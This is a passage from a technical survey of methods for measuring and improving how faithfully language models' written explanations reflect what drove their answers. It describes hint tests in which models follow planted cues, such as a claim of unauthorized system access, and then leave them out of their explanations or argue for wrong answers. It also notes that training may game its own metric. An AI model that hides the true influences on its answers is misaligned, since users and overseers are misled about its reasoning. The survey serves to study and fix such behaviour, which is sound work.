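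The editing model also makes mistakes. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 edited questions from each dataset and found errors in 6% of those from BBQ and 10% of those from MedQA. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, 2026) used a different editing model on BBQ and found that it often confused which answer referred to which person. They relabelled the people "Person 1" and "Person 2" to prevent this. They also replaced the KL divergence with the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 like the explanation-implied effect. The total variation distance for the nursing question is 0.44.

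An edit can only test a feature that a person or model has thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the search for such features. They show a language model 30 examples from a task and ask which features might affect the decision. For each feature, they create two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less, and count how often the decision flips in each direction. They report a hidden influence if the decision flips significantly more often in one direction and no more than 30% of the responses involved cite the feature as a reason.

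Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), this search found known biases, such as gender and racial bias, and new ones, such as a preference for Spanish-speaking applicants. In hiring, the effects were 3 to 5 percentage points. In one loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Detecting an effect this small took 2,500 applications. The test can miss a feature that helps some applicants and harms as many others, because the flips cancel out. Matton and colleagues' method can detect such a feature, because it measures the size of the change in each question regardless of direction.

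### What each approach can detect

LAMP can show that the model barely responds to a factor on its list, which is a reason to doubt that the factor mattered. But because LAMP varies only the listed factors, it cannot detect one that the list omits. The merging step may also cause an omission by dropping a reason that the model gave only once or twice in ten replies.

Concept edits can reveal when an explanation cites a factor that had no effect and when it omits one that did. They also help with the longer film review in which occlusion missed the famous director, because editing the concept "director" changes both mentions at once. The editing model may well list the director even if nobody suspects an influence. The edit would still fail if the review also named the director's best-known film.

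By itself, Matton and colleagues' method only evaluates explanations. It becomes part of a hybrid method when its results are used to correct the explanation or, as Luo and colleagues propose, to remove the concepts the explanation didn't cite from the input and have the model answer again.

One advantage of LAMP is that it can vary a reason that corresponds to nothing in the text. A model might say that a reviewer's final verdict matters more than any earlier complaint. No edit to "Slow but superb" removes that rule, but LAMP can give it a lower weight and ask the model again. The new probability would still show only how the model responds to being told that the rule matters less.

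## Can importance scores make a model's written explanation more faithful?

LAMP and the concept edits can reveal that a model's stated reasons are wrong, but they don't change the written explanation. Attribution scores can help change it. They indicate which words influenced the answer and can steer the model towards those words as it writes. *Faithfulness Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) does this inside the network, without retraining.

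In one of their examples, a model had to say which range contains 153 + 44. The prompt also included a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and that the correct answer was D, 700 to 899. The model chose D and wrote that the sum is 197 and that 197 lies between 700 and 899. With the intervention, it wrote that it chose D because it had got the correct answer through the system. It then worked out that the sum is 197 and that it should have chosen A, 100 to 299.

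### How Faithfulness Serum works

As a language model writes, each layer of the network has its own attention weights for the earlier tokens (words or parts of words). The weights are positive and add up to 1. Faithfulness Serum increases the weights of the tokens that mattered to the answer, so that the model draws on them more.

To find those tokens, Alon and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Brandl and Eberle compared with self-explanations. At each layer, starting from the output's score, it divides the relevance of a unit $j$ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

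$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received 1.5 from one unit below and 0.5 from another. The unit that supplied 1.5 gets a relevance of 0.6, and the one that supplied 0.5 gets 0.2. Repeating this down to the input gives every token a score. Alon and colleagues use a variant, PE-LRP, that also traces information about each token's position.

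The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Let the model answer the question.
2. Compute a relevance score $R_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token of the question, including any hint.
3. Ask for an explanation. For each token the model writes, add the scores to its attention weights in a few chosen layers $l$:

$$A_i'^{(l)} = A_i^{(l)} + \alpha R_i$$

Take the review "Slow but superb", with invented numbers and a strength $\alpha$ of 0.06:

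| | slow | but | superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention while writing the explanation | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Relevance to the answer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Attention after the intervention | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.09 |

Attention to the word "superb" triples. Because the scores are never negative, they show the model which words to attend to but not whether a word counted for or against the answer.

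Computing these scores from the model's internals takes one backward pass, whereas perturbation takes many queries. But the method needs the model's weights, so it doesn't work on a model available only through an API.

Alon and colleagues intervene in layers 17 to 19. To choose these layers, they converted the intermediate state at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B into scores for the answer letters. Over 100 questions, the score of the model's final answer stayed near zero in the early and middle layers, then rose sharply after layer 17. The intervention therefore acts where the final answer starts to emerge.

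Alon and colleagues set $\alpha$ as high as they could before the explanations became too repetitive. The formula adds to the weights without rescaling them, so on a long question the additions can sum to more than the weights' original total of 1, and the model begins to repeat itself. They count an explanation as repetitive if the number of different words is below 40% of the total. The share of repetitive explanations rose sharply at an $\alpha$ of about 0.06 for Llama and 0.10 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used those values.

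### The hint test

To measure faithfulness, Alon and colleagues planted an influence and checked whether the explanation admitted it. They adapted the test from research on chain of thought:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that suggests a different answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Ask for an explanation and count it as faithful if it credits the hint.

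The experiment used four kinds of hint: the claim of unauthorized access, a block of metadata with an answer field, a statement that a Stanford professor indicates a certain answer, and code that accepts only one answer. For each kind, it collected 1,000 cases per model in which the model followed the hint, using exam questions from MMLU. Llama followed the professor hint so often that 1,182 questions were enough, while the code hint required 3,378.

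They scored the explanations with a larger Qwen model and a keyword check. The model judged whether each explanation mentioned the hint or relied on it, and agreed with three human reviewers on 93% of a sample of 96. The keyword check looked for words such as "professor" or "unauthorized", but some of its other keywords, including "system" and "function", could easily appear in an explanation that has nothing to do with the hint.

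The planted hint is known to have changed the answer, and most faithfulness measures have no such factor. But the hint test covers only that one factor, and unlike the concept edits of Matton and colleagues, it doesn't check whether an explanation also cites factors that had no effect.

### What the intervention added

Alon and colleagues asked for explanations with two different questions. The general one was "What were the reasons behind your choice?" The specific one asked for the true reason, with data from the question first and then, separately, "any hint that is external to the question". The table shows the share of explanations that credited the hint, according to the judge model:

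| Model and hint | General question | General, with intervention | Specific question | Specific, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unauthorized access | 8.6% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama, metadata | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| Llama, professor | 36.1% | 47.7% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama, code | 2.8% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |
| Qwen, unauthorized access | 14.1% | 29.6% | 12.5% | 30.3% |
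| Qwen, metadata | 11.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen, professor | 66.3% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| Qwen, code | 14.4% | 17.3% | 9.8% | 17.1% |

The intervention raised all of these rates, though some of Qwen's gains are very small. With the general question, most explanations still left out the hint, except when Qwen was given the professor's hint.

The keyword check gave mostly similar results. For Llama with the general question, mentions of the professor rose from 47.0% to 65.0% and mentions of the code from 7.7% to 17.7%. But for Qwen, mentions of the code fell from 20.9% to 19.6%.

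Alon and colleagues also ran Llama on four other question sets. Across these and MMLU, they report 96 comparisons of the rate with and without the intervention. It rose in 87, stayed the same in one and fell in eight. Seven of the eight declines came with the specific question, and four were drops of 7 to 11 percentage points. Alon and colleagues discuss three of the eight, call them minor, and suggest that a strength tuned for the general question may be wrong for the specific one.

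The two scoring methods sometimes show changes in opposite directions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the specific question and the unauthorized-access hint, the judge's score rose from 52.5% to 74.5% while the keyword score fell from 62.1% to 51.2%. The same happened on SciQ, another science set. The model may have started describing the hint without using the keywords, but such large changes in opposite directions make any single percentage hard to rely on.

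A variant that adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each explanation did better. It raises $\alpha$ while the text stays varied and lowers it when the text becomes repetitive, and it took about seven attempts per explanation. With the general question, Llama's rate rose from 15.9% to 32.0% for unauthorized access and from 10.7% to 34.0% for code. But the procedure aims for 35% to 45% different words, and Alon and colleagues themselves treat anything below 40% as too repetitive.

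Guidance can also make the rest of an explanation worse. In one example, the model received a hint and correctly answered that the amnion secretes the fluid that protects an embryo. Its ordinary explanation described the amnion correctly but left out the hint. The guided explanation credited the hint but attributed the protective function to the chorion, a different membrane. Alon and colleagues measured repetition but not factual accuracy, so we don't know how common such errors are.

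### Do the scores themselves matter?

Paying more attention to the question might help whatever the scores are, since the hint is part of what the model rereads. Alon and colleagues tested this in part by replacing relevance propagation with two simpler sources. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate which tokens the model used. The layer-to-layer version copies attention from the answering stage directly into the explaining stage. These are Llama's results on 100 cases per hint type, with the general question:

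| Source of the scores | Professor | Code | Unauthorized access | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 34% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Layer-to-layer attention | 36% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Attention rollout | 45% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Relevance propagation | 49% | 10% | 16% | 10% |

Relevance propagation did best every time, even though Alon and colleagues used the best value of $\alpha$ for each of the other sources. For the professor's hint, attention rollout achieved 11 of the 15 points gained. The source of the scores therefore seems to matter, but more for some hints than for others. A stricter control would give every question token the same score or shuffle the scores among the tokens, but Alon and colleagues report neither.

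The intervention worked best at layers 17 to 19 for all four hints, compared with the other groups of three layers tested. Intervening only on the first sentence of the explanation raised Llama's rate for unauthorized access from 8.6% to 9.3%, while intervening on the whole explanation raised it to 15.9%.

Another choice is which output the scores explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies that output, among other things. Faithfulness Serum computes scores for the first token the model generates. In the published examples, the model's replies begin with "Answer:", so the scores may partly explain why the reply starts with that word rather than why the model chose its answer. Scores computed for the answer letter gave similar gains (13.5% for unauthorized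 access, compared with 15.9% for the first token). This is reassuring if the two sets of scores are nearly the same, but if they differ, the gains may depend less on explaining the right output than the method assumes.

### A better question or better scores?

For Llama and the unauthorized-access hint, asking a specific question raised the rate far more than the intervention did. The specific question alone raised it from 8.6% to 48.3%, the intervention alone raised it to 15.9%, and both together raised it to 62.3%. But this is the most favourable case for the specific question. Across the eight combinations of model and hint, it did better than the intervention in four and worse in four, and for Qwen it lowered the rate for two hints. Using both gave the highest rate in six of the eight combinations.

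Alon and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the general and specific questions. These are two older commercial models on which the intervention is impossible. With 50 cases per hint, the specific question raised Gemini's rate for the unauthorized access hint from 54% to 72% but lowered GPT-4o's rate for the professor hint from 54% to 42%.

The specific question worked with Llama, which shows that self-explanations are unfaithful partly because of how the model interprets the question. The hint is still in the prompt when the model explains its answer, so the model can report it without attribution scores. But when asked for "reasons", the model often argues for the answer instead of reporting the hint.

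But the specific question reveals what to look for, because it tells the model that there may be a hint outside the test question, which is correct in this test. Two other prompts revealed less. One asked for the exact words in the test question that guided the choice, and the other asked for an explanation using only the information the model considered important. For unauthorized access, their figures were only 6.0% and 12.3% without the intervention, and rose to 13.8% and 18.2% with it.

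Outside an experiment, the user rarely knows which influence to ask about. If a famous director's name changed the label a model gave a film review, asking about external hints would not help, because the name is part of the review. Relevance scores might still identify it. This is the best argument for adding post-hoc analysis to a self-explanation, but the hint test doesn't cover this situation, since every case contains an obvious outside influence.

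The test also leaves out hints that had no effect. An explanation is only informative about a hint if the model credits the hint more often when it affected the answer than when it didn't. If the specific question led Llama to credit the hint in 48% of the cases where it changed the answer and 45% of those where it didn't, the explanations would pass the test at a rate of 48%, but a reader could learn almost nothing from them about whether the hint mattered. The intervention should do better, because an ignored hint ought to have low relevance, but Alon and colleagues did not check. They already had suitable cases, since Llama did not switch to the suggested answer on 2,378 of the 3,378 questions they gave it with the code hint.

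How often the model credits a hint also depends on who gives it. Llama credited a taxi driver's hint in 2.3% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, compared with 21.2% for a Stanford professor's. The intervention raised these rates to 13.0% and 43.8%, which still left a large gap between the two.

### Giving the model the important words

A simpler approach puts the important words in the prompt. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) have a model give an answer and explain it. They then give the model five words that mattered to the answer and ask it to revise the explanation, up to three times. The words come from the model's attention, from integrated gradients (which adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from blank to the real text), or from importance scores that the model gives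 when asked.

They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three reasoning tasks. Their test resembles the hint test on a smaller scale. GPT-4o inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, and if the answer changed, the explanation had to contain the inserted word. These are the average shares of explanations that failed:

| Explanation | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.8% |
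| Most typical of 20 explanations | 49.7% |
| Revised after the model's own written critique | 47.6% |
| Revised with words the model named | 37.2% |
| Revised with words from integrated gradients | 36.3% |
| Revised with words from attention | 36.0% |

This is a direct comparison between a hybrid and self-explanation alone. Asking the model for a list of words and then for a new explanation achieved nearly the whole improvement, without access to the weights. Post-hoc analysis added only about one percentage point.

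Some of the improvement may have occurred even with randomly chosen words. If an input has 20 words, five chosen at random will include the inserted word 25% of the time, so a model that mentioned all five would reduce the failure rate from 54.8% to about 41%. Wang and Atanasova don't report a test with random words. They do consider length, since longer explanations are more likely to include the inserted word. The revised explanations were longer, but those revised after a written critique were the longest and improved the least, so length alone can't explain the results.

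Alon and colleagues do not compare their intervention with a prompt that lists the highest-scoring words. That comparison would show whether changing the attention weights is worth the extra effort.

### Rationales that raise accuracy

Researchers first put attribution scores into prompts to get better answers, not more faithful explanations. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, introduced a method called AMPLIFY. At the time GPT-3 was too large, and too closed, for methods that need gradients, so they took the scores from a much smaller *proxy model*, usually GPT-2:

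1. Find examples that the large model gets wrong.
2. Keep those where the proxy is also wrong and most confident, measured by its probability for the wrong label minus its probability for the right one.
3. Compute which five words most support the *correct* label according to the proxy.
4. Put the examples in the prompt, each with a sentence naming its five key words as important clues to the correct answer.

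Across seven tasks, GPT-3's average accuracy rose from 56.8% with ordinary worked examples to 67.2%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 60.8% to 72.7%. Examples with human-written reasoning reached only 58.0% and 62.9%. The largest gains came on small test sets. On Snarks, which asks which of two sentences is sarcastic, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 91.6%. The published percentages fit a set of 36 questions, so the gain is six questions.

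Much of the improvement seems to come from the choice of examples. With randomly chosen examples that still included key words, the averages were 59.3% and 62.0%, only slightly above ordinary prompting. Krishna and colleagues don't report results for the selected examples without key words.

The key words are those GPT-2 associates with the correct answer, so they cannot explain why GPT-3 gave its answer. Krishna and colleagues were not aiming for faithfulness. When they selected the examples whose explanations were most faithful to GPT-2, the proxy model, average accuracy was 64.3% for GPT-3 and 69.7% for GPT-3.5, about three points lower than with their usual selection.

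In *Self-AMPLIFY*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) computed the scores on the model itself instead of a proxy, which was feasible because their models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. They used methods such as SHAP and DeepLift, which traces contributions back through the network much as relevance propagation does. They also tried rationales that the model wrote in its own words after seeing the correct answer. On the 7-billion-parameter models Mistral and Zephyr, these free-text rationales gave higher accuracy than rationales built from DeepLift scores in 15 of 20 settings. For example, when Mistral was tested on CommonsenseQA with prompt examples it had answered correctly, accuracy was 60.7% without rationales, 66.7% with DeepLift rationales and 67.6% with free-text ones.

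Here too the scores and rationales justify the correct answer, even for examples that the model had got wrong. A rationale can therefore be useful for teaching without accurately describing what the model did. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* turns attribution scores into training examples, and a language model can also rewrite the scores as fluent text for readers.

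### Revising an explanation by contradicting it

An explanation can also improve through trial and error, with no scores for individual words. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, start from the idea that contradicting a faithful explanation should change the model's answer. If the explanation is "The reviewer calls the film superb", the contradiction might be "The reviewer does not find the film superb". The procedure runs as follows:

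1. Have a language model explain the answer.
2. Have it write a statement with the opposite meaning.
3. Give the statement to the model being explained, as a hint alongside the original question, and see whether its answer changes.
4. Show the explaining model its earlier explanations with their scores, ask for a better one, and repeat.

An early version of *FaithLM* (2024) used GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 to explain answers from Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, so these were not self-explanations in the strict sense. After 20 rounds, the explanations scored higher than both a single prompted explanation and a chain of thought on all three tasks (commonsense questions, reading comprehension, and cause and effect). A similar loop improved the prompt used to request explanations, and the improved prompt also worked on related datasets. The published version also reports consistent gains in faithfulness and closer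 agreement with human rationales, though that agreement is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Some of the rewrites meant to contradict an explanation did not. In a check of 100 samples per dataset, two trained classifiers labeled at most 86% of the rewrites as opposite in meaning to the original on the commonsense questions and at most 82% on cause and effect. When a rewrite fails to contradict the original, the answer can stay the same, and a faithful explanation can then get a low score.

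A more serious problem is that the loop optimizes the same score that is used to measure its success, and that score can reward the wrong explanations. "The review is positive overall" doesn't explain why the model chose "positive", but it can score well because its contradiction, "The review is negative overall", is very likely to flip the label. Twenty rounds of revision could therefore push explanations towards restating the answer.

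A changed answer may also show only that the model is easily swayed by statements in its input. In Alon and colleagues' experiment, an unsupported statement about a professor's opinion changed Llama's answer on about 85% of the questions, although that opinion had played no part in the original answer. Chuang and colleagues conclude from a theoretical analysis that their score is a sound measure of faithfulness, but a model this suggestible would often change its answer when a reason was contradicted, even if that reason hadn't influenced the original answer. As a control, researchers could contradict plausible reasons that perturbation tests had already shown to have no effect on the answer. If this changed the answer as often as contradicting the model's stated reasons did, the score would be measuring how easily the model is persuaded.

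## Can a model be made to rely on the reasons it gives?

Faithfulness Serum and the revision loops rewrite the explanation but don't change the answer. Luo and colleagues change the answer so that it depends only on the stated reasons, and their method doesn't require access to the model's weights. Developers with access to the weights can instead train the model until its explanations name the factors that tests show affect its answers.

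### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues call their method the removal wrapper. It uses a second, auxiliary model alongside the model under study:

1. The auxiliary model lists the concepts in the question, such as the ages, genders and skills of two job candidates.
2. The model under study answers and explains. The auxiliary model marks each concept that the explanation credits.
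3. The auxiliary model deletes every other concept from the question.
4. The model under study answers the reduced question in a new session, without seeing the original question or its first reply. The user receives this second answer and its explanation.

In the nursing question, the wrapper would delete both genders, because GPT-3.5's explanations never mentioned them, and query the model again. It deletes everything the explanation leaves out, without measuring whether gender had an effect. This takes about five calls, while Matton and colleagues needed about 500 to measure the effects.

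The wrapper deals only with omissions, so a concept that an explanation credits stays even if it had no effect. The wrapper guarantees a complete explanation only if the auxiliary model makes no mistakes and the second explanation credits the same concepts as the first. But explanations vary, and if a share $q$ of them credits a concept, two runs differ on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. In the nursing question, 62% of the explanations credited age, so two runs would differ on age 47% of the time, and the wrapper would delete age in one run and keep it in the other.

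### What removal achieved

Luo and colleagues first tested Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B without their wrapper on 2,000 factual questions, each with a hint towards a randomly chosen option. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen's explanations credited the hint in 22.5% of cases and Gemma's in 12.0%. The wrapper deletes any hint that the explanation doesn't credit, so the model returns to its original answer and the case no longer counts as one that the hint changed. With the wrapper, the figure is therefore 100% by construction.

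They then took about 100 questions per model on which the hint had worked and measured the correlation between each concept's effect and how often explanations cited it. The wrapper raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it to only 0.48 and 0.57. But each question had just two concepts, the question itself and the hint, so a high correlation is almost certain once most hints have no effect and are not mentioned. A filter that deleted every hint without reading the explanation might score just as high.

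The BBQ questions are a harder test because nobody deliberately added the influence. Luo and colleagues used 100 of them to compare the wrapper with two alternatives. One was a prompt asking for a faithful explanation, and the other was modular prompting, in which the model splits the question into parts and answers each in a separate session. The table shows the correlation and the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), the share of prediction errors that explanations remove.

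| Measure and model | No method | Faithfulness prompt | Modular prompting | Removal | Removal and modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Correlation, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correlation, Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| NSG, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| NSG, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
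| NSG, Gemma-4-12B | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Removal alone did little for the small Qwen model and slightly lowered the NSG of the larger one. All the 90% intervals overlap with those for no method, except for the NSG of the small Qwen model with both methods combined.

It is clearer where removal works when we count hidden concepts, which have a large effect but few mentions. The count fell from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen model and from 19 to 10 for Gemma, but rose from 15 to 16 for the small Qwen model. The small Qwen model was also the least consistent. Two of its explanations disagreed about a concept 11.4% of the time on average, compared with 7.7% and 6.2% for the others.

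### A faithful explanation of a different answer

The second explanation describes the second answer, so it explains an employer's decision only if the employer adopts the wrapper's answer as that decision. If the employer has already rejected a candidate based on the first answer and runs the wrapper afterwards to get reasons, the candidate receives faithful reasons for the wrapper's answer, not for the rejection. A bank that must give the reasons for a loan decision would face the same problem, so it would have to use the wrapper from the start.

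Luo and colleagues do not report accuracy. It probably rose on the hint questions, because a random hint usually points to a wrong option. On other questions, the wrapper may delete something important. In the eating-disorder case, it would delete "alert and oriented" only because this relevant fact was missing from the explanation, and the deletion would probably change the treatment Claude recommended.

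### Training on agreement between attributions

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* keeps the whole question and trains the model instead. Its training data come from the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, a collection of over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Like CC-SHAP, it compares the input words that drove the answer with those that drove the explanation, but it uses LIME or integrated gradients in place of Shapley values. For each training question, the team proceeded as follows:

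1. Have the model answer, and compute an attribution score for every input word.
2. Sample five explanations of that answer and compute the same scores for each.
3. Measure how well each explanation's ranking of the words matches the answer's ranking.
4. Keep the best-matching and worst-matching explanations as a pair.

With LIME, this takes 3,000 perturbed inputs per question. The match is the Spearman correlation, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words:

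$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

For "Slow but superb", the Shapley values rank "superb" first, "but" second and "slow" third. An explanation driven most by "superb", then "slow", then "but" scores 0.5, while one driven most by "slow", then "but", then "superb" scores −1, so the first would be the preferred explanation $e^+$ and the second the rejected one $e^-$.

The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

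$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(e^+)}{p_0(e^+)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(e^-)}{p_0(e^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of an explanation under the original model, $p_\theta$ is its probability under the model being trained, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred explanation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ controls how close the trained model stays to the original.

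These are the average correlations with LIME on new questions from the training dataset. In the middle column, the trained model explains answers that the original model gave:

| Model and dataset | Original model | Original answers, trained explanations | Trained answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ECQA | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Llama 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
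| Llama 3B, ECQA | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |

The middle column, which compares the trained model's explanations with the original model's answers, helps to show whether training improved the descriptions of the old behaviour or changed the behaviour itself. For the larger model, nearly all of the gain remains in this column, so the new explanations fit the old answers better. For the smaller model, most of the gain appears only when the trained model also gives the answers. Its behaviour may have moved towards its explanations, or the correlation in the middle column may be lower only because the explanations and answers come from two different networks.

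All of these gains are small. The team emphasises percentages, but the worst-case score on ARC-Easy that "nearly doubles" went from −0.019 to 0.018. On ECQA, picking the best of five explanations from the untrained 8B model gives 0.313, far above the trained model's average of 0.206, though training avoids the computation needed to choose the best one each time. Training Qwen2.5-7B achieved almost nothing, as the score for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.108 to 0.109 and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

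The rejected explanations were essential. When the team trained the 8B model only to imitate the preferred ones, its average on ECQA dropped from 0.182 to 0.107.

The gains carried over to other question sets. After training on ECQA or ARC-Easy, the correlations on CODAH and ARC-Challenge rose by 0.015 to 0.026 when the trained model gave both the answer and the explanation. Accuracy on the training datasets changed by no more than about one percentage point. But the accuracy of the 8B model trained on ECQA fell from 81.3% to 77.7% on CODAH and from 76.2% to 73.9% on ARC-Challenge, so the team's claim that accuracy does not suffer holds only when a model is tested on the same dataset it was trained on.

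### Training on the word that mattered most

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* uses a simpler training signal. The researchers replaced each word of a text with a redaction marker, one at a time, and found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's own label. They turned this word into an explanation in one of three forms. For the film review, these would be the word itself ("superb"), the redacted text ("Slow but" followed by the marker), and a counterfactual (such as "Slow but mediocre").

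They then trained two Tulu-2 models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, to write such explanations after their own answers. The loss is the standard one for imitation and counts only the explanation's tokens $e_t$, given the text $x$ and the model's label $\hat y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(e_t \mid x, \hat y, e_{<t})$$

Each run used 50,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 from the models' earlier training so that they would not forget other skills.

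An explanation passes if the edit it implies changes the model's label. Pass rates rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and form. The table shows the results for the one-word lists, with the accuracy of the labels:

| Model and task | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 12.0% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| 7B, entailment | 19.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
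| 7B, news topics | 24.8% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| 13B, sentiment | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| 13B, entailment | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| 13B, news topics | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

A pass rate of 30% is better than it looks, because often no single word can change the label. On sentiment, even the words the researchers found by testing passed only 34.2% of the time for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model.

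A bigger concern is that accuracy on news topics fell by about 22 percentage points for both models, although the researchers write that accuracy "is not significantly changed after training". A model that is less certain of its labels may change them more easily, which would raise the pass rate even if it chose no better words for its explanations. Consistent with this, when the researchers trained the models on correct labels instead of explanations, accuracy on news topics rose to about 90% and the pass rate for word lists fell by roughly half. Measuring how often a random word changes the trained model's label would show how much of the gain comes from choosing better words.

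Training on word lists for sentiment also raised the 13B model's pass rate by 7.2 points on entailment and 4.4 points on news topics. The other two forms did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

### Rewarding the mention of what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained free-text rationales. They inserted something into a question, either a random word or an opinion such as "My friend says the answer is B", and recorded whether the answer changed. The model then explained its answer to the altered question. With $I = 1$ if the insertion changed the answer and $M = 1$ if the explanation mentioned it, the reward is

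$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M = I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model therefore gets no reward if it leaves out an insertion that changed its answer or mentions one that didn't. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn the reward half of the time.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 explanations per question and compares each reward with the group's average. If an insertion mattered and four of the 16 explanations mention it, the average reward is 0.25. Those four get a training weight of about 1.7 and the other 12 about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to mention the insertion. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

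Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a whole dataset. On balanced data, a score of 0.6 means, for example, that explanations mention 80% of the insertions that mattered and 20% of those that didn't. They trained on questions about entailment and social situations (e-SNLI and Social-IQA) and tested on new questions from those datasets and on two other datasets, ComVE and StrategyQA:

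| Insertion and model | Training datasets, before | After | Other datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random word, Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Opinion, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opinion, Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

On the training datasets, these gains are much larger than those from attribution pairs. The table shows clear transfer to other datasets only for opinions, and strong transfer only for Qwen, although Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent.

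They also report that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and they suggest that it had partly learned an abstract rule about disclosure. But their results table gives 0.178 as the score for the model trained on opinions and tested on random words. Training on random words raised the score for opinions only from 0.038 to 0.057.

In a separate experiment, the models were trained to say only "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. When the insertions were random words, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55. Yet models trained this way still left the influence out of their explanations, so being able to detect an influence was not enough to make them disclose it.

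Cheah and colleagues did not measure how training affected the accuracy of the answers. They computed the influence labels only once, from the model before training, and warn that its decisions may since have drifted towards those labels. This would raise the score even if disclosure had not improved.

### Better explanations or a better score?

All three training studies reward a measurable property and then report that it increased. The training could have taught the model something about its own decisions or taught it to exploit a quirk of the measurement. A test that was not used in training can help distinguish these two explanations.

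The attribution pairs did poorly on such a test. After training with integrated gradients, the LIME correlations changed by between −0.005 and 0.004. The team concludes that the two methods capture different kinds of importance. LIME and integrated gradients picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The team calls this moderate agreement, but random rankings would produce the same figures. The attribution method therefore almost entirely determines which explanation the training prefers.

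The team replies that the training cannot be exploiting noise, because it used only the Spearman correlation, yet the cosine similarity also rose, by up to 93%. The 93% rise was from 0.011 to 0.021. Both measures compare the same LIME scores, so a quirk of LIME could raise both.

One-word explanations have a related weakness, since the researchers used the same redaction test to build the explanations and to score them. Some skill did carry over to a different form of explanation, as models trained on word lists for sentiment then wrote better counterfactuals, although they had never practised replacing a word. The researchers also point out that the words changed with the task, from "hate" and "love" for sentiment to "Iraq" and "Google" for news. The models were therefore not using one fixed list, but a model could choose such words from general knowledge of each task, without knowing what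 had influenced its own label.

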